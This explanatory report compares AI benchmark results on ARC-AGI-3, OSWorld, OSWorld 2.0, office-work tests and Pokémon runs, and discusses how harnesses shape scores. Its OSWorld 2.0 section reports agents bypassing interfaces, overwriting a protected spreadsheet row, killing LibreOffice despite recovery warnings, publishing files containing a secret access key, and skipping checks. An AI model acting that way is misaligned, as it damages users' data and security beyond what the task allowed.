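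Other companies caught up within weeks, and the test is saturated for the leading models. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list uses GPT-6's Provider Adapter score, so the other high scores may also come from similar harnesses.

Some smaller and cheaper models, however, score high on ARC-AGI-2 and low on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% and 2.6%. Unless their harnesses held them back, skill at the grid puzzles does not automatically carry over to the games. This is some evidence against treating a high score on either test as a measure of general ability.

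### Which harness is fairer?

ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it treats all models alike, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes. The first argument has some force for comparing companies' models, but the same harness can affect models differently. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. People also disputed whether the older interface that ARC Prize used for GPT-5.6 Sol lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had. If it did, the scores of 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol were measured under unequal conditions.

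The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because a human tester does not forget every thought after each key press. The adapter also supplies no knowledge of the games, according to OpenAI, and other developers can use the same features. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

The bottom rows of the table also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. In the standard harness, Astra did better with its reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%), possibly because, without hidden reasoning, the model does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, the 62.7% score shows a real weakness in deciding what to write down, though Astra could work out nearly all the games when it didn't have to make that decision.

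Both scores are still worth reporting. Outsiders cannot read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves, which makes it harder to check how a model solved a game. Each company's adapter also works differently. Chollet called this "a potential parity issue" but accepted it as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes the two kinds of result separately.

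Comparing scores from different harnesses has already caused confusion. A comparison that spread in September set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and it appears in OpenAI's launch table with a footnote about the harness. The technology news site TNW repeated the comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the same standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. However, the headline overstates the harness's role. Sol had the same two memory settings in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%, though on the public games. Most of the improvement belongs to the model, since Astra did far better than its predecessor in either kind of harness.

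### Perfect scores on the public games

Independent developers' systems scored at or near 100% before Astra did, but only on the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho at 100%, at a cost of $2,986, and Retrodict at 99.9% for $654. Both date from July. A third system, baseline1, scored 99.0% for $400.

These systems work in broadly similar ways. A language model writes down its theory of the game, in baseline1's case as a Python program that simulates it. The system then tests the theory against the recorded moves and uses it to plan. Retrodict's model cannot make more moves based on a theory until the theory reproduces everything that has happened so far. This addresses the failures ARC Prize found in the spring, because a false belief about what a click does will usually conflict with some earlier move. Giving a model tools without requiring these tests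 helped much less. ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness with memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2%.

The public scores are weaker evidence of a model's ability because anyone can study the games. A developer can play all 25, see where a system gets stuck and adjust it, so the result reflects the developer's understanding as well as the model's. To illustrate the problem, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human solutions. Developers also report most of these scores themselves. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score, achieved with Opus 5, with the model's official 30.16%. But ARC Prize does not give outside developers the hidden games (*Schema*, 2026), so the two figures almost certainly come from different sets of games.

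ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of whether its public or semi-private games are harder. Its paper describes the public games as deliberately easier, while its current testing policy describes them as harder. The scores from earlier in the year fit the paper's account. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%.

Researchers also disagree about what makes the games hard for AI. ARC Prize argued that reading the picture was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 had almost mastered one game once a handcrafted harness supplied the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning. In one run, its agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and typically needed 77% as many actions as the human baseline on the levels it cleared. This is good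 evidence that planning was not the main problem, but weaker evidence that perception was, since an agent can see every shape correctly and still fail to guess the rule that connects them. ARC Prize's evidence is also limited, because success in one game does not show that models read the others equally well.

### Does Astra's score show AGI?

TNW reported that OpenAI announced "the AGI era" based on the 99.9% score. The launch announcement quotes Kamradt, who described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" and called it a meaningful step change in how well a model could handle new environments.

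ARC Prize did not accept the larger conclusion. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The organization pointed out that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules (the same move in the same situation always has the same result) and a fixed goal for every level. Real work often has none of these features. For example, a scientist may get a different result from the same experiment and may have to decide whether the question was worth asking.

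In the spring, ARC Prize presented its human test results as "the receipt" for its statement that AGI did not yet exist. By September, the leading model had beaten the human baseline, but ARC Prize says it had made clear at the launch that a saturated benchmark would not be proof of AGI. These positions are compatible, although it is reasonable to suspect ARC Prize of moving the goalposts. A system's failure to learn simple games that many untrained people can learn is a good reason to deny that it has general intelligence. Learning the games removes that reason but does not prove that the system has general intelligence.

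Outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained Astra on, which makes it harder to tell how much the result shows about general ability. The hidden games were new to the model, as far as anyone can tell, but by September the format had been public for more than five months. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests was uneven. In OpenAI's launch results, the score rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a science test, and from 0.19 to 0.84 (out of 1) on transcribing string quartets from sheet music, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a life-science test. On an index of general performance from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. In the firm's tests, Astra did better than Sol on long pieces of knowledge work and made fewer false statements, but it did worse on customer support for a bank,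 scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. If Astra had gained a general ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, one would expect more even improvement.

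## OSWorld, everyday work on a computer

OSWorld, a benchmark released in April 2024 by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three other institutions, tests whether AI agents can do office work on a computer. The programs are well known and have many manuals online, but one job can involve several programs, hundreds of buttons and instructions that change halfway through. The ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, are unfamiliar by design but have only a few controls and rules that never change.

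### How an agent operates a computer

A computer-use agent works on a virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software. The harness sends the model a screenshot along with the user's request, and the model chooses an action, such as clicking at specific coordinates or typing text. The harness carries out the action and sends a new screenshot a few seconds later. This continues until the model reports that the task is finished or runs out of steps.

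In one OSWorld task, a slide presentation is open and the user asks for a duplicate of the last two slides. An agent might click on one slide in the side panel, hold down Shift and click on the other, then open a menu and choose the duplicate command, looking at a new screenshot after each step. When the agent stops, a program checks the state of the machine to see whether the presentation is correct. An agent that edits the file with a script gets the same credit as one that uses the menus.

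Harnesses differ in ways that affect scores. Some accept one action per screenshot. Others let the model send several at once, which saves time, but the model then acts without seeing the intermediate results. Some also provide a terminal, where the model can type commands instead of clicking.

### From 12% to 86% on short tasks

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks in programs such as the Chrome browser, the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12.24%. The models had trouble finding the right place to click and often lacked knowledge of how the programs worked.

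The human testers were college students and typically needed about two minutes per task, according to a later review by the research group Epoch AI. Most tasks take fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes. About 8% are deliberately impossible, for instance because the program lacks the requested feature, and the agent is supposed to say so.

In July 2025 the OSWorld team repaired many of the tasks and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 43.9% that month and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% in October. In December an agent built by the company Simular reached 72.6%, just above the human baseline. The agent made ten attempts at each task and selected one, and with a single attempt it averaged 66.0%.

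OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the baseline in March 2026 with 75%, as Future Humanism (2026) reported. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, close to the 85.0% in a June table from R&D World (2026). The company Intelligence Indeed had reached 90.2% with an agent that could also write code.

A score above the human baseline is less impressive than it seems. The students took the test before it was repaired, so faulty tasks probably caused some of their failures. Some students were also using programs they didn't know. A careful office worker with a little practice might well score above 72% on the repaired version.

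One result suggests that developers can train computer use more or less separately from other skills. Holo3, a model that H Company built specifically to operate computers, scored 80.4% in April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, had scored 72.1% the month before.

### Faulty tasks and shortcuts

Epoch AI inspected every task in OSWorld and judged about 10% of them invalid because of serious errors, which it considers a normal rate for AI benchmarks. Some had the wrong expected answer. A task about rental cars asked for pickup on the 10th and return on the 11th, but the grading program also required both times to be noon, which was not in the instructions. Other checks were too lenient. When asked to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, an agent could shrink it to an unreadable 10% and still pass.

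The review also found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks entirely in a terminal, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with scripts. Better programming, rather than better use of the screen, may therefore explain some of the rise in scores, but it can't explain most of it. An agent that passed every task in both groups would still need to pass about three quarters of the others to reach 86%.

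Many instructions were ambiguous. In one task, the agent had to align a text box to the right, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this meant moving the box or the text inside it. Guessing what the user wanted was often the hardest part of such tasks. About 10% of tasks depended on live websites, so they could become harder or impossible as the sites changed.

Epoch AI did its review when the best scores were just under 70%, and the OSWorld team may have repaired more tasks since. If about 10% of the tasks are still invalid, scores of 86% to 90% leave little room for improvement.

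### OSWorld 2.0, with tasks that take hours

In June 2026 the same laboratory released *OSWorld 2.0*, a much harder test. Its 108 tasks range from visa applications and bookkeeping to video editing and engineering drawings. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 on the original test.

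To keep the test repeatable, the designers built 31 websites, including imitations of email, banking and team-chat services. The agent can receive new messages while it is working. In some tasks it can also question a simulated user, a language model that is given certain facts about the task and answers only from those.

A task has 27.25 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI explains in its guide to the test that these carry different weights. Programs do most of the checking, but 11.5% of the total score depends on language models' answers to yes-or-no questions. Two people completed each task before the designers accepted it, which shows that the tasks are feasible but not how often a typical office worker would pass every checkpoint on the first try.

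A request to file a travel expense claim illustrates the difficulty. The agent starts with the company's reimbursement guide open and has to find the correct account codes and the rules for uploading documents. The receipts and tickets are in the user's email, and the matching charges are in a bank account. The form also asks for employee details that the user never mentions, so the agent has to find them in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask before submitting.

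Claude Opus 4.7 found much of the evidence and carried it through a long series of screens, but by the time it submitted the claim, it had lost the exact daily allowance and some details of the attachments. It earned partial credit for the claim but did not complete the task.

### Launch results and the main failures

Claude Opus 4.8 did best at launch, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. It had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, although their partial scores were nearly the same, at 48.9% and 49.5%. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $350 per task completed.

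GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did worse on longer tasks. They finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than about two and three-quarter hours. Length doesn't fully explain the failures, because the agents also failed most of the shorter tasks.

The designers attribute most failures to how agents handle information over a long task, rather than to clicking or programming. Agents lost track of requirements in the original request, such as a file format or a naming rule. They also ignored information that arrived while they were working. In a purchasing task, a chat message replaced an approval rule and a later message changed the budget and permitted vendors, but the agents often continued with their original plan.

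Agents also guessed when they should have asked the user. In weaker runs of a student visa task, the agent submitted the application without the required financial evidence instead of asking for it. Only six of the 108 tasks were labelled as testing this, so there is less evidence for this failure than for the others.

Skipped checks were more widespread. An agent would submit a form and treat the submission as proof that the form was correct. Sometimes it noticed an error but did not fix it. Every model the designers analysed spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

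Some failures seem to have happened simply because the model worked from occasional screenshots. On a hotel booking page, a pop-up advertisement kept moving. The model could correctly locate the close button, but the button had moved by the time the harness clicked. A person could easily close the pop-up. A faster model or a video feed might fix this without any improvement in reasoning.

Cases like this help explain why tasks that are easy for people were often hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the models and 44% were hard, judging by the models' average partial scores. The group is small (the percentages fit 9, 18 or 27 tasks), but the result differs from the evaluation group METR's earlier finding that the time a person needs for a software task is a good guide to whether an AI system will succeed.

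The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 worked mostly outside the visible screen, with 78% of its effort going to code, files and direct connections to programs. In the purchasing task, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible screen and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed an approval from one of the people involved.

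Both models often worked around obstacles. In about a third of their 216 runs, they bypassed the interface a user would see. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings. Another published a project without noticing that the files contained a secret access key. The score measures the finished work, so an agent can earn credit for a task while causing damage that no checkpoint covers. The designers report safety checks separately.

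### Scores since the launch

Later results are hard to compare. The designers published a revised version in August with different tasks and grading. Some developers use only the offline subset (tasks that need no internet connection), and others supply their own harness. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* lists runs from a data company that supported the project, and the company Steel's leaderboard gives the conditions behind each score. The table combines figures from these two sources and OpenAI.

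| System | Partial score | Full completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Full set, designers' run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Full set, Snorkel AI listing |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Full set, Snorkel AI listing |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | 44.3% | Full set, another Snorkel AI listing |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 69.6% | 39.3% | Full set, Snorkel AI listing |
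| Sai (Simular) | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular's own agent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic's run, modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | none given | Offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | none given | Offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | none given | Offline subset, best of three runs |

Snorkel AI does not explain why Opus 5 has two results at the same reasoning setting. One may come from the June version and the other from the August version. Neither completion rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108. The rates do fit 43 out of 97 and 33 out of 105, so each run probably left some tasks out. If the higher-scoring run left out 11 tasks and the model would have failed all of them, counting them would lower its rate from 44.3% to 39.8%.

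Differences in how Anthropic ran the test also seem to matter more than which model it tested. Anthropic first reported a partial score of 70.6% for Opus 5, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the grading model instead of the designers' Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its published comparison of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, as reproduced by Tabbit, Opus 5 scored 75.4%, presumably with the modified tasks and grading. This 4.8-point difference is almost twice the gap between the two models in that comparison.

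The number of steps allowed can greatly change the gap between two models. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7% with a limit of 150 steps, while Opus 4.7 had 20.3%. At 500 steps they were almost equal, at 49.5% and 49.1%. GPT-5.5 sent several actions per step, while Opus 4.7 sent only one. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent a separate component for running terminal commands, so its results belong in a different category from those of agents that mainly work through the screen.

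Astra's 72.6% is the highest offline score in the table, but OpenAI published no completion rate for Astra. At the start of December, Snorkel AI's list did not include Astra, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The best published completion rates therefore come from slightly older models and are between 31% and 44%, depending on the run. That is a large improvement on 20.6% in June, but these agents still leave more than half the tasks unfinished.

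OpenAI says Astra is better at several things agents got wrong at launch. According to the company, Astra asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and it takes in new requirements without losing track of the original request. In OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, Astra's rate of bad outcomes was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's own findings, and the overall OSWorld 2.0 score does not show which kinds of failure became less common. Astra was also faster, taking about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with 75 for Sol.

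### Why partial scores and completed tasks differ so much

Suppose a task has 12 checkpoints and an agent passes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its partial score averages 90%, but its chance of passing all 12 is 0.9^12, or about 28%. The same arithmetic appears in arguments about errors building up over a long research project.

The Opus 5 run with a partial score of 68.3% completed 31.4% of the tasks. If it had passed each checkpoint independently 68% of the time, it would have completed about 1% of tasks with 12 checkpoints each, or about one in 33,000 with 27 checkpoints, which is closer to the real average. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks. On the tasks it didn't complete, its partial score averaged about 54%.

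This is partly because checkpoints depend on each other. An agent that misreads a rule at the start of an expense claim may fail several checks as a result. Tasks also differ in what they require, so an agent that can't use a particular engineering program will do badly on every task that needs it. In both cases, the failures share a cause rather than occurring at random every few steps.

Systems can also rank differently on the two measures. Simular's agent has a higher partial score than the lower of the two Opus 5 runs but completes fewer tasks. With maximum rather than medium reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher partial score (41.5% against 33.9%) but completed slightly fewer tasks. The partial score may matter more to someone who plans to review and finish the work, while the completion rate is a better guide for someone who hopes to hand over the whole job. However, the completion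 rate counts one minor error the same as a completely wrong result.

As with ARC-AGI-2, the launch scores are better evidence about unfamiliar tasks than later ones, because all 108 tasks are now public. But they are weaker evidence about a generality gap, because OSWorld 2.0 made the tasks longer and the grading stricter, which can lower a model's score even if the model is no worse at new kinds of problem.

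### Business automation and paid work

AutomationBench, from the business software company Zapier, tests whether agents can carry out business workflows. Claude Opus 5 led it at its launch in July 2026 with 26.9%. In September, Astra scored 41.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, according to OpenAI. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports November scores of 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2 on a business automation test that is almost certainly the same one. If it is, the top score doubled in under four months.

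*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a broader test, Agents' Last Exam, with more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields. Agents work on real Windows and Linux machines, through the screen or a terminal, and graders compare the results with hidden reference answers. Only about a third of the public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so the test measures professional work more than skill at using graphical interfaces.

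On the current version of that test, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 at 46.7%. The original GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in OpenAI's September results, but OpenAI probably used an earlier version of the test, so the lower score doesn't show that the newer model is worse.

The harness also affects scores on office work. On MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Astra scored 15.8% in OpenAI's programming tool Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, so part of the low score in ChatGPT must come from something other than the model. Even the higher score is far below what Astra achieves on graduate-level science exams.

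APEX-Agents, a test of work in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting, helps show whether agents fail at random or keep failing at the same tasks. It comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI systems. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed about 45% of the tasks on a single attempt, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash at just under 50%. According to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Fable 5 solved 246 of the 480 tasks, or 51%, across four runs.

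Repeated attempts helped only a little. If each attempt had an independent 45% chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 91% of the tasks at least once. Instead, the model mostly failed the same tasks each time. Those tasks probably needed some knowledge or skill that the model lacked, which developers may be able to supply by training it on similar work.

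## Pokémon, one long game played to the end

AI agents usually need thousands or tens of thousands of steps to finish a Pokémon game, compared with about 300 actions for a task in OSWorld 2.0. The player guides a young trainer who travels around a fictional region, catching creatures and training them to fight. To finish Pokémon Red or Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s, the player must win badges from eight gym leaders, get through a cave called Victory Road and beat a final series of opponents. Battles are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter.

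David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, began having Claude play Pokémon Red as a side project in 2024. He explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to see how Claude handled very long tasks. The game is suitable because progress often depends on something the player did, or missed, much earlier. For example, the player needs an ability called Strength to push boulders in Victory Road, and gets it by finding a set of gold teeth in another area and returning them to their owner. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored the teeth on its first visit to that area. Much later it realized it needed them, and its notes helped it go back quickly.

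In a game this long, the harness repeatedly replaces older history with a summary, so agents depend heavily on their own notes, and bad notes can ruin a run. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026) describes a small model that wrote "All movement directions fail" and then relied on this note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

Larger models have become better at this. After 14,000 steps, an early Claude player had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files sorted into folders, according to Anthropic figures that Hu quotes.

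### What each harness supplied

Three series of runs became well known, one for each of the leading companies' models. Hershey built the harness for Claude. A software engineer with no connection to Google built the one for Gemini, as BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* reported. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, compared the harnesses as they stood in about mid-2025:

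| Run | Information besides the screenshot | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Location, walkable squares, state of the team | Route finder | Summaries and notes in files |
| GPT | Location, state of the team, money, colours of squares | Buttons, a small map the model built itself | Goal list and notepad |
| Gemini | Positions of objects, type of each square, whether it is walkable | Route-finding agent, code, tools the model wrote itself | Notepad, map markers, a running map |

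The extra information compensated for the models' poor vision. A developer who tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red called their vision "Really Bad" in *Research Notes*. A list of walkable squares let a model cross a room even when it couldn't tell a wall from a floor.

All three harnesses paused the game while the model was thinking, but otherwise had little in common. One run's length was reported as 406 hours and another's as 6,470 steps, with no way to convert between them. Step counts weren't comparable across harnesses either, because some harnesses allowed more button presses per step than others. The developers mostly had free access to only one company's models, and full runs were expensive, so nobody ran all the models in the same harness.

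Karten and colleagues built the PokéAgent benchmark to allow a fair comparison. In one part, agents play Pokémon Emerald, a later game, as far as the first gym, and the game keeps running while they think. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner (someone who practises finishing games as fast as possible) took 18 minutes. In the organizers' harness, which had a route finder and separate agents for jobs such as battle strategy, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes.

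Frontier models without a harness made almost no progress. General-purpose programming harnesses also did badly, because the agents lost track of how far they had got. The winner of the accompanying competition finished in 40 minutes, faster than the average person. That team used a language model to divide the route into parts and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks by trial and error. Its time is good evidence of what a specialized system can do, but not of how a general-purpose model handles a new game.

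### Claude's route to a finished game

Claude 3.7 Sonnet began playing Pokémon Red in February 2025 and needed about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym. An earlier Claude model had failed to leave the starting location. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May, and GPT-5 finished Red in August in 6,470 steps. OpenAI's o3 had needed 18,184, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*.

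Claude took until the following year. Opus 4.5 reached Silph Co., an office building with many floors, after about 29,000 steps and spent just over 50,000 more there. It then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches control the barriers. It couldn't work out how, and it wrote its mistakes into its notes. It eventually found the key it needed, apparently by chance, and got as far as Victory Road.

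Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps but then spent months on the boulder puzzles. Opus 4.7 solved them and finished the game in May 2026. About two months earlier, a Gemini model had finished Blue with help roughly comparable to Claude's, although it could also write programs to find its way.

### The card key and the boulder switches

To get through Silph Co., the player needs a card key found on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 often missed it, even though the harness put a small text label on characters and items. When it did notice the key, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. It also treated items on the ground as worthless. Because it couldn't keep track of where it had looked, it searched the same floors for weeks, until it picked up the key on one trip for no obvious reason.

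Poor vision made the key easy to miss, but better exploration would have made up for that. A player who checks every object on the floor will find the key without recognizing it, and one who keeps good records will know which floors are left to search. Opus 4.7's problem in the same building was more clearly one of vision. It had the key but mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't find where to use the key. It gave up, did something else and solved the problem when it came back.

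In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. Opus 4.5 apparently could not see the switches. Opus 4.6 could see that one square looked different and sometimes suggested that it might be a switch, but more often it took the square for an item or decoration. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many possibilities for this to work well.

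Some of this was a memory problem. By this stage of the game, a child would notice a strange square because they know what items look like, but Opus 4.6 didn't remember. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles, but it deleted the note while tidying its files. It also reasoned poorly. If the boulder has to go on a particular square and only one square looks unusual, that is the obvious one to try. Opus 4.6 sometimes stated a plan to look for the right square first, then got distracted by a ladder and went back to pushing boulders.

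Opus 4.7's most important improvement was probably that it could see the switches, but the puzzles still weren't easy. In one, the model had noted a switch to the left but took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left. It was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches Dig, an ability that takes the player straight out of a cave. Previous Claude models had used Dig when they got confused, which reset the puzzles.

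### Did the new harness finish the game?

The harness often changed when a new Claude model came out, so it is hard to tell how much each model improved. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for enlarging part of the screen and another for saving screenshots. Nobody ran the older models in this new harness, which also let the model press more buttons in one step. The larger steps make Opus 4.7's step counts look better than those of earlier models, though it may have needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to get equally far.

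However, the new tools don't explain the success well. Opus 4.7 could see the boulder switches without enlarging them. The saved screenshots seem to have helped only occasionally, such as when the model realized it had mistaken a Pokémon Center, where the player heals the team, for a shop. Hershey had also removed help over time, including visual hints and a second copy of Claude that criticized the player's decisions.

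Runs with much less help are stronger evidence that the models themselves improved. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, using only screenshots, "with no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information". OpenAI later said that GPT-5.6 Sol had also finished FireRed with a vision-only harness, in a publicly streamed run. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed an overlay to make sense of the screen in 2025. If harnesses explained most of the progress, results should have got worse as developers removed the help.

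### From 0.48% to a badge with screenshots alone

The best earlier results without such help were very low. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten games from the 1990s, three of them secret. The models received screenshots, a short description of the goals and controls, and their own notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, each averaging 0.48% across the ten games. Both got 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land and scored zero on the other nine. On Pokémon Crystal, GPT-4o scored 0.9% and every other model scored zero.

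Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that same month but couldn't reach the first checkpoint in Crystal, a very similar game. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Gemini harness, which had special tools for navigation and memory. Its developer also updated it several times during the run and sometimes gave the model direct instructions. Slow responses don't explain the difference, because Pokémon waits for the player.

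Models in VideoGameBench also had problems other than sight. In a Zelda game, every model noticed that the exit was at the bottom of the screen, then kept pressing "down" wherever its character was standing. Gemini 2.5 Pro clicked all ten targets in a simple practice game but finished only five of ten small mazes. The researchers ran each model once per game and stopped runs that weren't progressing, so more time might have raised the scores a little. In another experiment, seven agents with general computer tools chose their own games but still won none in a week, according to AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*.

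Anthropic did not publish the number of steps, the cost or the code for Fable 5's run, so Hu built a similar harness. On each turn, the model saw one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, a summary replaced the older history. The game was a Chinese fan translation, and it did not pause while the model was thinking. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

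This is good evidence for Anthropic's claim up to the first of eight badges. It doesn't show that Fable 5 could use screenshots alone to get through Silph Co. or Victory Road, where earlier models spent most of their time. Hu estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars.

Other companies' models can now win the first badge too. In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues had several models play Pokémon Blue through a general-purpose programming harness, the kind that had done badly in the PokéAgent tests. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6 all won the badge. Opus 5 was fastest, at about 44 minutes of game time, while Grok 4.6 took about three times as long.

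The human record is about 11 minutes, a quarter of Opus 5's time. But in the Emerald test, average players took about four and a half times as long as the best speedrunner. If the ratio is similar for Blue, Opus 5 plays at about an average player's pace, not counting the time it spends thinking.

### Walkthroughs and unfamiliar games

Players have published detailed guides to Pokémon games for decades, and models have been trained on them. Hu's logs contain clear evidence of this contamination. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop and deliver it, but the game didn't mention the parcel until turn 219. The model also used the official English names of towns and characters in its notes, although the on-screen text was in Chinese.

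Hu's prompt had told the model not to rely on its memory of Pokémon. The prompt for Hershey's original project contained a similar reminder, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon*. Such instructions can't remove a model's knowledge, which will still affect what it expects to see.

Knowing the walkthrough is not enough to finish the game, however. Earlier Claude models also remembered the plot and the rough locations of important items, but still got stuck for tens of thousands of steps. They seem to have remembered little about how to solve the individual puzzles. Memory can also mislead a model. Fujinuma and colleagues cite a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro needed soda but looked for tea because it had confused two versions of the game. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* reports that when Hu gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 the same FireRed game and harness, it had no badge after about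 2,000 actions. It had got about as far as Fable 5 did in 700, although Kimi K3 may have remembered the game in less detail.

A better way to find out how much the guides help is to test the same model on other games. Hu ran Fable 5 on three more, all in Chinese:

| Game | Turns | Furthest point | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireRed | 2,000 | First badge at turn 1,785, then the next route | $73.50 |
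| Sapphire | 2,000 | First badge at about turn 1,110, then the second gym leader | $93.87 |
| Crystal | 763, with restarts | Stuck on the first route | not given |
| Team Rocket Edition | 2,000 | Middle of the first mission | $113.44 |

In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu found that the model again wrote down the route in advance for a well-documented game. Hu attributes the faster progress mainly to letting the model organize its notes however it liked and removing the harness's advice to keep button sequences short. That would be a large effect for such small changes, but the game was also different and Hu ran it only once.

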